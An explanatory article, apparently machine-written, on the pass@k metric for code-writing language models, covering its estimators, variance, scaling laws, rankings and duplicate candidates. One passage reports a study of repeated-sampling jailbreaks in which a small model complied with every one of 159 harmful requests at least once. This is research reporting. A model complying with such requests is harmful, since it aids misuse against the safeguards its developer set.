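# Pass@k and the effect of several candidate programs on measured coding accuracy

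## What it means to solve a task in k tries

Pass@k (read "pass at k") measures how well a language model writes programs. Researchers have the model write k programs for each task in a set and run every program against automatic tests. A task counts as solved if at least one of its k programs passes, and pass@k is the probability of that outcome, averaged over the tasks. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single program works. At larger k the score can only rise or stay the same, because failed programs don't lower it. But a person who asks a model for code usually wants one working program, not ten programs to search for one that works.

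### How a model writes a program

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a symbol such as a bracket. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the task description and everything written so far. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the program is finished. Each program that a model produces for a task is a *candidate*.

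Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different candidates. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Pass@k* that sometimes only a variable name or the shape of a loop changes, and sometimes the whole algorithm does. Small early differences can have large effects because every later token depends on the earlier ones. If the first line happens to sort a list, the rest of the program will probably rely on that list being sorted.

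Temperature controls how random the draws are. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T). For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen more often. A temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the less likely tokens are chosen more often. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which in theory yields the same candidate every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice the answers of commercial services still vary at that setting.

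Temperature matters for pass@k because varied programs help when only one has to pass. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's original Codex model. Users cannot always adjust the temperature, however. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists it among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

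### Unit tests and benchmarks

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. One task in the Codex paper is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. The task description gives three examples: the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should yield 12, a list of five 3s 9, and the list 30, 13, 24, 321 0.

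A candidate might skip the check for oddness and add up every number in an even position. It would return 12 for the first list and 9 for the second, which are both correct, but 54 for the third, which is wrong. If the tests had stopped after two lists, this would have been a *false pass*, meaning an incorrect program that passes the available tests.

A candidate solves a task only if it passes every test, which is much harder than passing most of them. Jiang and colleagues ran a coding agent once on each of five tasks from a benchmark of real software repairs. On average, its changes passed 80% of the tests, but it solved only one of the five tasks. Some papers, such as *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), report the share of tests passed as a separate score for partial correctness, which does not measure how many tasks a model solves.

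A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with tests and a scoring rule. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published with Codex, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model sees a function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the body. Newer benchmarks use repositories, which contain the complete code of real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a problem report from a project and edits the project's files. Unit tests then run on the modified code, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the change passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already worked. Repository benchmarks usually call pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, the *resolved rate*. The tests that decide the score are called *hidden tests*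 because the model does not see them while it works.

### Four measures from one table

Each task has a *per-task success rate*, p, which is the probability that one fresh candidate for that task passes. This rate varies widely between tasks. Chen and colleagues report rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for their 12-billion-parameter Codex model on three HumanEval problems. The problem with a rate of 0.9 asks the model to add one to every number in a list, and the one with a rate of 0.17 involves odd numbers in even positions.

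The table below shows an invented benchmark of five tasks with four candidates each.

| Task | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 of 4 |
| C | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 of 4 |
| D | fail | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 4 |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 4 |

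*Pass@1* is the probability that a single candidate passes, averaged over tasks. The shares in the last column estimate this probability for each task, and their average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 5 = 0.40. Drawing only one candidate per task would give a single column, and the scores for the columns range from 0.20 to 0.60. Evaluators therefore tend to draw many candidates per task and average the results, and for larger k they average over the possible groups of k candidates.

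*Pass@4* is the probability that at least one of four candidates passes. Four of the five tasks (A, B, C and D) have at least one passing candidate, so the score is 4/5 = 0.80.

*Pass^4* ("pass hat four") is the probability that all four attempts pass. Only task A passes all four, so pass^4 is 1/5 = 0.20. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which must handle the same request properly every time.

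The *correct ratio* is the share of all returned candidates that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 0.40. It equals pass@1 because every task has the same number of candidates. If a tool had returned only two candidates for task A, both correct, the correct ratio would fall to 6 of 18, or 0.33, while pass@1, which averages over tasks, would stay at 0.40.

The two measures can differ just as widely on real data. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analytical work rather than programming, but it computes both measures from the same runs. GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one group. Its pass@3 was 0.542 and its pass^3 was 0.312, so it succeeded at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15. On the other 11 of those 26 tasks, it succeeded once or twice.

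Somebody who picked one of the four candidates for each task at random would get a correct program 40% of the time. Reaching 80% requires a *selector*, which is a rule, model or person that picks one program out of several without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests. A selector makes no difference on task A, where every candidate is correct, or on task E, where none is. The entire difference between 0.40 and 0.80 comes from tasks B, C and D, which have both correct and incorrect candidates.

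### From a search budget to pass@k

The any-of-k rule goes back to a Stanford project on translating pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used a model to propose up to 100 translations for each line. The system combined these into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. It compiled each program and ran it on a few public tests, stopping when one passed them all or the budget ran out. It then had to submit one final program, which was judged on both the public tests and hidden ones.

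In 2019, Kulal and colleagues measured what they called "success rate at B", not pass@k: the share of test programs for which their system produced an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials the success rate was 44.7%, against about 25% for the single most probable translation. On problems the model had not seen in training, it was 28.4% with 10 trials and 34.2% with 100. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) later scored search methods by the fraction of problems solved in B attempts, and *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020) compared methods at 10 and 100 attempts.

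The 2021 Codex paper credited Kulal and colleagues with pass@k, gave the measure its present form, and introduced a more stable way to estimate it. Chen and colleagues drew candidates independently and at random, whereas the 2019 system had worked down a list without trying the same combination twice. More importantly, the Codex paper dropped the requirement to submit a single program, so a task counts as solved if any of the k candidates passes the tests.

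The two rules can score the same programs differently. In the task about odd numbers, for example, the first two lists could be public tests and the third a hidden test. If the faulty candidate comes first, the 2019 system stops there, submits it and fails the hidden test, even if the next program is correct. Under the 2021 rule, that next program solves the task. The 2019 score therefore depends on which program the system chooses to submit, while pass@k does not.

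Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an "oracle" that knows the unit tests, and they noted that a person using a model for autocompletion has no such tests. Later papers have not always defined the metric as carefully. In *Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis on program-writing models, van der Vleuten (2023) found that the older pass@k calculation was still in use alongside the newer one, and that this and differing sampling settings made results hard to compare.

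### What the k candidates can be

"K candidates" can refer to quite different things, and the person or program that checks them differs too.

In most benchmark papers, the k candidates are independent samples, meaning the model receives the same request k times and no answer influences another. Two samples can still be the same program. The benchmark's hidden tests do all the checking, with no user involved.

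A programming assistant may instead show its user a list of suggestions. GitHub Copilot, for example, offers up to ten. The tool selects and orders them, so they need not behave like independent samples, and the programmer has to read them and choose. *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure called pass@Topk, which is the fraction of the top k suggestions, collected over several attempts, that pass. It is therefore a kind of correct ratio and differs from pass@k. If the four candidates in the table were the top four suggestions, pass@Top4 would average 0.40 over the five tasks, while pass@4 is 0.80. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) applies the any-of-k rule to a model's "top-K outputs", a phrase that suggests a ranked list more than a set of random draws.

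A user can also ask for several solutions in a single reply. Each later solution then depends on the earlier ones, because the model computes each new token from all the preceding text. This may make the solutions more varied if the user asks for different approaches, or it may repeat one misreading of the task in all of them. The user then checks the solutions, often with only the code to judge them by.

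Finally, k can count repeated runs of a coding agent, a system in which a model reads files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results until it stops or exhausts its budget. An agent may run its own tests during an attempt. The benchmark's hidden tests then check the final state, while in ordinary use a developer reviews it. Runs count as separate attempts only if each starts from a clean state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this a condition for using the standard formulas for pass@k and pass^k, since leftovers from one run could help or hinder the next. Each run is also expensive. Jiang and colleagues argue that an engineer runs an agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and keeping the best result. The maintainers of SWE-rebench, a benchmark for such agents, warn that reporting only the best of several runs can overstate what a model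 can do. Snorkel (2026) has added pass@3 and pass^3 to the pass@1 figures on its leaderboard of coding agents.

The k in pass@k should never count unit tests. Jiang and colleagues show that an evaluator can inflate the score by putting the number of tests in one submission into the pass@k formula as if each test were a separate attempt. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although neither has solved its task. Their larger demonstration uses simulated agents, so it shows how big the error can be but not how often published scores contain it.

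### The question behind the number

Practitioners disagree about how much pass@k tells a user. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that it tells very little. He compares the measure to rolling a twenty-sided die and hoping for one particular face. The chance of success is 5% on a single roll, but the chance of at least one success in 100 rolls is 99.4%. He makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable automatic checks and no human involved. The glossary entry *pass@k*, by contrast, describes the measure as "closer to how models get used in practice" than a single try. According to Anthropic's guide, the first try is often what matters most in coding, but pass@k suits tools where one success is enough.

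A correct program among k candidates is useful only if someone or something can pick it out. In some settings a good test suite does this with little effort, while in others a programmer has to do it by reading the candidates. Whether a published pass@k score describes what a user would actually get therefore depends on how the model is used.

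## How the score grows with k, in theory

### A single task

For one task, the per-task success rate p determines how far pass@k rises above pass@1. A single candidate fails with probability 1 − p. If the candidates are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula holds even when some candidates are identical, because p is the chance of success on every draw, whether or not the draw repeats an earlier program. It does not hold for several solutions written in one reply, because they are not independent.

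The table below applies the formula to the three HumanEval problems for which Chen and colleagues gave Codex's success rates.

| Success rate p | pass@10 | pass@100 | Candidates needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 17 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 598 |

Extra candidates help most on tasks of moderate difficulty. A second candidate adds little on easy tasks, and even ten add little on very hard ones. At k = 10, the largest possible gain over pass@1 is about 70 percentage points, for a task where each candidate has a probability p of passing near 0.23. Each candidate adds less than the one before. The kth raises the score by p(1 − p)^(k−1), the chance that it passes after all the earlier ones have failed.

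### Estimating the score from samples

Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of candidates. The most direct way is to generate exactly k candidates per task and check whether any passes. This estimate is correct on average, but each task contributes either 0 or 1, so the score can change a lot from one evaluation to the next.

Chen and colleagues instead generate n candidates per task, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. They then work out how often a group of k candidates, picked at random from the n, would contain a success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(n, k) possible groups, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one success:

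1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 1 of 10 candidates passes and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five, and 126 of them leave out the passing one, so the estimate is 0.50. When there are 200 candidates and k is 100, the number of groups has 59 digits, so Chen and colleagues' published code rearranges the expression into a short product of ordinary fractions.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true pass@k on average. Any group of k candidates is a set of k independent draws from the model, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore also (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, which makes the estimate noisier but does not change its average.

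Substituting c/n for p in the formula for a single task can give too low a score. With 1 success in 10 and k = 5, it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 instead of 0.50. With 3 successes in 10, an example in Lee (2025), *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, it gives 0.83 instead of 0.92. The substitution is equivalent to picking five candidates from the ten and putting each one back before picking the next, so the same failed program can be picked twice.

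A task with p of exactly 0.1 has a pass@5 of 0.41, but this does not by itself make 0.41 the better answer, because the evaluator sees only c, which varies from one set of ten candidates to the next. The next table shows the results of many evaluations of a task whose true success rate is 0.1.

| Passing candidates out of 10 | How often this happens | Estimate from c/n | Standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
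| 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The standard estimate of pass@k equals the true value on average, while the shortcut of substituting c/n for p gives scores that are too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a c/n that is too low reduces the score more than a c/n that is too high by the same amount raises it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For pass^k the curve bends the other way, so the same shortcut gives scores that are too high on average.

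Larger samples reduce the error slowly. With 50 candidates instead of 10, the shortcut would average about 0.397 on this task, and Chen and colleagues found that some gap remains even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator who uses the shortcut can therefore make a model look better just by drawing more samples.

### How many samples are enough

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one occasion. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive its exact variance for a single task:

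variance = Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k

w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k candidates have exactly r members in common. If n equals k, there is only one group, so the estimate is either 0 or 1. As n grows, the groups share fewer members and the variance falls. For a task with p = 0.1 and k = 5, the standard deviation is 0.49 with n = 5, 0.33 with n = 10 and 0.23 with n = 20. On a benchmark of 164 such tasks, the size of HumanEval, the standard deviation of the average score would be about 0.038, 0.026 and 0.018.

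Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, calculated the largest error that this kind of noise could cause, whatever the tasks' success rates. On HumanEval, the 95% margin is at most 5.0 percentage points with n = 32 and k = 16, and 3.4 points with n = 128 and k = 32. With the larger n and k, it is at most 1.4 points on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, and 7.9 points on a mathematics contest with only 30 questions. They conclude that n should be two to four times k. Similarly, Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for k up to 100, and *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, sets n to at least 2k.

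These rules work because errors on individual tasks cancel out over a whole benchmark, but they do not make the estimate for one hard task reliable. With n = 200 and k = 100, the Codex problem with p = 0.005 has a true pass@100 of 0.39. In 37% of evaluations none of the 200 samples would pass and the estimate would be 0, and in another 37% exactly one would pass and the estimate would be 0.50. *MaP* (2025), on evaluating models during training, concludes that the estimator's variance is drastically lower than that of a single yes-or-no trial, but for a task this hard it is much higher.

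A further source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the noise between runs on the same task from the differences between tasks. For the average pass rate over M tasks with N runs each, the variance is

(V + R/N) / M

where V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and R is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of one run. More runs reduce only the R/N part. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, the correct standard error was 0.073, while treating all 400 runs as if they were separate tasks gave 0.025. How much this matters depends on the claim. To say how a model does on one fixed benchmark, an evaluator needs only enough runs. To say how it would do on other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator also needs enough tasks. The margins that Fang and colleagues calculated cover only the noise between runs.

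### Counting tests instead of candidates

The formula gives a meaningless number if n is not the number of candidates. Jiang and colleagues describe one such error, in which an evaluator counts unit tests as attempts. If 4 of 10 tests pass, the formula then gives a pass@5 of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976. If 2 of 5 pass, it gives 1.000, because a sample of all five tests must include the two that passed.

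Using the number of tests as n inflates the score, because the formula returns 1.000 whenever fewer than k tests fail. A program that passes only one of five tests therefore gets a perfect pass@5. With one program per task, the correct n is 1, which is too small to estimate pass@5.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents that attempted ten tasks eight times each. Counting tests gave the agents pass@5 scores from 0.959 to 0.975. Counting attempts, where an attempt succeeded if it passed at least 95% of the tests, gave one agent 0.125 and the other two 0. The same agent ranked first both ways. They attribute the mistake to current practice in general, but the only implementation they identify is their own, CodeBench. Readers can check a published pass@k for this mistake by looking for the number of attempts per task.

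### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

The calculations so far are for a single task. A benchmark averages over many tasks, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores.

Suppose that an "even" model has p = 0.3 on every task. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. An "all-or-nothing" model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 30%, because more attempts don't help on tasks it never solves. The all-or-nothing model does better on pass^10, the probability that all ten attempts succeed, where it scores 30% and the even model scores almost zero.

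These two models are the extreme cases. For any benchmark with average success rate m, pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. It equals the upper limit when every task has the same success rate, and the lower limit when every rate is 0 or 1. Most models fall in between. If a model had p = 0.6 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest, its pass@1 would again be 30%, and its pass@10 would be about 50%. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving.

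A benchmark's average pass@1 should not be put into the formula for a single task, because tasks do not all have the same p. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. If every problem had been equally hard for it, its pass@10 would have been about 97%, but Chen and colleagues measured only 70.2% even with 100 samples. Brooker's example of a twenty-sided die, where 100 rolls make success almost certain, has the same limitation when applied to a benchmark, since the die has the same chance of success on every roll.

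### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

On any one task, each additional candidate multiplies the probability that every candidate fails by 1 − p, so this probability decays exponentially. With p = 0.5, it is about 0.001 after 10 candidates and about 10^−30 after 100. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that the average follows a power law, meaning that the failure rate is roughly proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. (They fitted the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is almost the same as the failure rate when pass@k is close to 1.) Doubling k then divides the failure rate by the same factor, however large k is.

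*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a benchmark's average failure rate can follow a power law in k even though the failure probability of each task falls exponentially. The simplest case is a benchmark whose tasks have success rates p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k over that range is 1/(k + 1), so the failure rate is 0.09 at k = 10 and 0.0099 at k = 100. This is roughly proportional to 1/k, a power law with b = 1.

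The tasks still unsolved after k candidates are mostly those where each candidate's chance of success, p, is below roughly 1/k. That threshold is about 0.1 for 10 candidates and 0.01 for 100. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many tasks have a very small p. If one task in ten has p below 0.1 and one in a hundred has p below 0.01, going from 10 to 100 candidates cuts the number of failures to roughly a tenth.

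Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate falls as k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions the converse is also true, so a power law in the average failure rate implies this density among the hardest tasks. A small b means many tasks are nearly impossible. At b = 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many candidates to halve the failure rate.

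They tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems given to a family of small open models, and on 159 harmful requests used in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The failure probability fell exponentially on each problem or request, and the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. It complied with every request at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

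None of these tests involved programming, but the argument applies to any set of tasks with a yes-or-no outcome. On a coding benchmark, however, the power law can break down. If some tasks have p = 0, for instance because their tests are faulty, pass@k levels off below 1. A real benchmark also has a finite number of tasks, so at very large k only the hardest solvable task still affects the decline in the failure rate, which becomes exponential.

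### Forecasting pass@k beyond the samples

The standard estimator requires at least k samples per task, which takes a lot of computation when k is in the hundreds or thousands. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to predict the score from fewer samples.

The usual method estimates pass@k for the small values of k that the data allow, plots the results on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues point out several flaws. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The benchmark may not follow a power law. Even if it does, the law may appear only at large k, in which case the line fits the wrong part of the curve.

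Instead of modeling the curve, their own method assumes that each task's success rate p comes from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution gives a forecast for any k. For large k, the forecast failure rate falls as k^(−α), so α corresponds to b.

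Because growth in the score at large k depends mostly on hard tasks, Kazdan and colleagues also draw more of their samples from them. Each new sample goes to the task that currently appears hardest, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. They compared forecasts made from 10,000 samples in total with scores computed from 10,000 samples per problem, and the new method was at least as accurate as the older ones in every case they tried. The sampling rule helped in simulations with a few very hard problems, but they could not clearly isolate its benefit on real data. The method requires independent attempts, so it cannot be used for agents that learn from their earlier failures.

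Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extended this approach to mixtures of several beta distributions and to pass^k. They had 80 attempts per question for 104 model-benchmark pairs, all in mathematics and science. Using only 5 attempts per question, they forecast pass^60 and the average of pass@1 through pass@60. The mean error was 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 15 points for the c/n shortcut. On a contest of 30 questions, however, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the standard estimator when there are at least k attempts per task, and the fitted mixture only when there are fewer.

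All such forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, and testing more tasks does not remove this dependence. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n runs per task determine only the first n moments of the distribution of the success rate p (the averages of p, p², up to p^n). Pass@k depends on the first k moments. With one run per task, an evaluator learns only the average success rate, so a pass@1 of 30% is consistent with any pass@10 from 30% to 97%.

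Two runs per task still leave a wide range of possible values for pass@10. Suppose both runs succeed on 15% of tasks, exactly one succeeds on 30%, and neither succeeds on 55%. A model with p = 0.5 on 60% of tasks and no chance on the rest would produce these results, and its pass@10 would be 60%. So would a model that always solved about 11% of tasks and had p of about 0.21 on all the others, but its pass@10 would be 92%. We could not distinguish these cases even with two runs on each of a million tasks. Forecasting pass@10 from such data therefore requires an assumption about which pattern is more plausible.

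### Rankings

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models because its rankings are unstable. They ran 11 models 80 times each on every question of four mathematics contests and ranked the models in several ways. They measured how many trials it took for each ranking to match the reference ranking from all 80 trials and stay the same. The best version of pass@k took an average of 69.5 trials on HMMT and 48.5 on BrUMO, while the researchers' own method took 44.2 and 27.1. On the other two contests, pass@k often failed to settle within 80 trials.

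The method is Bayesian. For each question, it assumes at first that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates this with the results. After c successes in n trials, the estimated rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaging over the questions gives a score and a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the starting assumption is right. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, 80 trials per question ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and about 199 were needed to reach 95%.

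The weakness in this evidence is the reference ranking. Hariri and colleagues prove that their score ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, which is pass@1. The reference is therefore the pass@1 ranking over 80 trials, and the experiment measures how quickly each method reproduces it. If one model always solves 40% of tasks and never the rest, and another has p = 0.3 on every task, the first has the higher pass@1 but the second has a much higher pass@10. The experiment would count this reversal as an error by pass@k, although both rankings are correct. The results do show that pass@k is an inefficient way to find which model has the higher pass@1, and that small differences between models need error bars. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one.

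Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together, each with its uncertainty. They tested a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on about 500 simulated business tasks, before and after additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The training raised the average pass rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business areas. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at k = 20. The trained version still had higher pass^k scores. Training probably made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones. Readers could not have inferred this from the improvement in pass@1 alone.

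Pass@k can show whether a model can produce a correct answer at all, which an average does not. Fang and colleagues use it this way to compare settings for diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text in varying order instead of from left to right. On HumanEval, two rules for choosing which tokens to fill in first had pass@1 scores of 58.4% and 72.5%, but their pass@k scores were 90.3% and 90.5%. The rule with the lower pass@1 found correct programs for almost as many problems, only less often. A high pass@k is useful when successes can be recognised automatically. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model can learn from a hard task only if at least one of its attempts succeeds, and tests can identify that attempt. A user who receives only one program gets a correct one at the pass@1 rate.

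## What duplicate candidates cost, in theory

Pass@k counts every candidate, including duplicates. If a model writes the same wrong program five times, the metric counts five attempts, although the tests have checked only one distinct program. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *Beyond Pass@k*, point out that two models can therefore have similar scores even if one mostly repeats itself and the other writes more varied programs.

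### Same text, same structure, same behaviour

Two candidates have the same text if they match character for character. Software can check this directly, but a single extra space makes them count as different.

Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in names, comments and layout. Software can detect this by deleting the comments, replacing each name the programmer chose with a placeholder, standardising the layout and comparing the results. Shirafuji and Watanobe (2023), in *Deduplicating and Ranking Solution Programs for Suggesting Reference Solutions*, did this with 150,483 correct Python programs submitted for 44 beginners' problems. Comparing the raw text removed 29.59% of the programs on average, and comparing the standardised versions removed 60.20%. The 10,699 programs for one problem had 380 different texts and 81 different structures. People wrote these programs,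 so the figures don't measure how often models repeat themselves, but they show how much the number of duplicates depends on the definition of a duplicate.

Other tools measure similarity on a scale. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, compares sequences of programming-language elements and gives each pair of programs a score from 0 to 1. In examples from Le Bronnec and colleagues, two functions that find the largest value in a mixed list score 1.00 although their variable names differ, and a pair with different control structures scores 0.68. Measuring shared words would reverse the ranking, giving the first pair 0.45 and the second 0.56.

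Two candidates have the same behaviour if they give the same output for every input. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) discuss in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*. In practice, researchers compare outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) defines equivalent programs this way. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, uses a model to write extra test inputs, runs the candidates on them and groups the candidates whose outputs are identical. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), even invalid inputs can help to separate the programs.

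The result depends on which inputs the researchers choose. In the task about odd numbers in even positions, for example, the faulty candidate that skips the check for oddness would be grouped with a correct program if the researchers used only the first two lists. Adding the third list would separate them.

Looser definitions can also merge right and wrong programs. Software engineers who study copied code often treat two pieces as clones even if their constants differ, so a program that keeps odd numbers and one that keeps even numbers could be clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java code pairs that many researchers have used to train and test detectors of same-behaviour code. They estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in the category they examined do not do the same job. The collection pairs pieces of code that share some function, such as copying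 a file, even if it is a minor part of each.

Pass@k depends on how the candidates behave. Two programs that give the same outputs on all the hidden tests pass or fail together, unless one is too slow. Text and structure matter more to someone reading a list of suggestions, such as GitHub Copilot's, because they have to work out when two suggestions do the same thing.

### Why repeats do not bias the score

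Suppose that a model can write only four programs for a task, with these invented probabilities:

| Program | Probability on each draw |
|---|---|
| Wrong program A | 0.60 |
| Wrong program B | 0.25 |
| Correct program | 0.10 |
| Wrong program C | 0.05 |

The per-task success rate p is 0.10, so five independent samples contain the correct program with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The formula needs no adjustment for repeats, because the model's tendency to write the incorrect program A is part of why p is only 0.10.

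Removing duplicates before calculating pass@k would introduce an error. If ten samples contain program A six times, program B twice, and the correct program and a third incorrect program once each, the standard estimate of pass@2 is 1 − C(9, 2)/C(10, 2) = 0.20, close to the true value of 0.19. If an evaluator first reduced the ten samples to four distinct programs, the same formula would give 1 − C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 0.50. It would treat A and the correct program as equally likely, although the model writes A six times as often.

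Duplicates use up tries that could have gone to different programs. Five ordinary samples miss the correct program 59% of the time, while a list of the four distinct programs always contains it.

### How many distinct programs to expect

If program i has probability q_i on each draw, it is missing from k independent samples with probability (1 − q_i)^k. The expected number of distinct programs is therefore

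Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^k], summed over all the programs the model can write.

Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) give this formula in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, a survey of the mathematics of throwing balls into boxes. Each sample is a ball, and each distinct program is a box. With five samples, the four terms in the example are 0.99, 0.76, 0.41 and 0.23, so the expected number of distinct programs is about 2.4. The term for the correct program, 0.41, is the pass@5.

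Each further sample is less likely to be a new program. The fifth has only a 20% chance of differing from all of the first four. If a model can write an unlimited number of different programs, the number of distinct ones keeps growing with more samples, but Gnedin and colleagues show that their share of all samples shrinks toward zero.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, or even how many programs are possible. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good-Turing method, a standard approach, estimates the chance that the next sample is a new program as the share of samples whose program has appeared exactly once. For the ten samples above, it gives 2/10, or 20%, although the true chance is zero because this invented example has only four programs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025),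 which applies such methods to language models' answers, notes that the resulting estimate of the total number of distinct answers is undefined when every sample is different.

An estimate of how many answers remain unseen can help decide whether to keep sampling. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) works through a case in which a model has answered a question 15 times and is assumed to have 21 unseen answers left, each with probability 0.01. Five more samples would contain 21 × (1 − 0.99^5), or about one, new answer on average.

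### Sampling without replacement

An ordinary sampler draws each program independently, so it can draw the same one again. Sampling without replacement excludes each program once it has appeared and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the first draw in the example is A, the other programs have a total probability of 0.40. The second draw is then B with probability 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, the correct program with probability 0.25, or C with probability 0.125.

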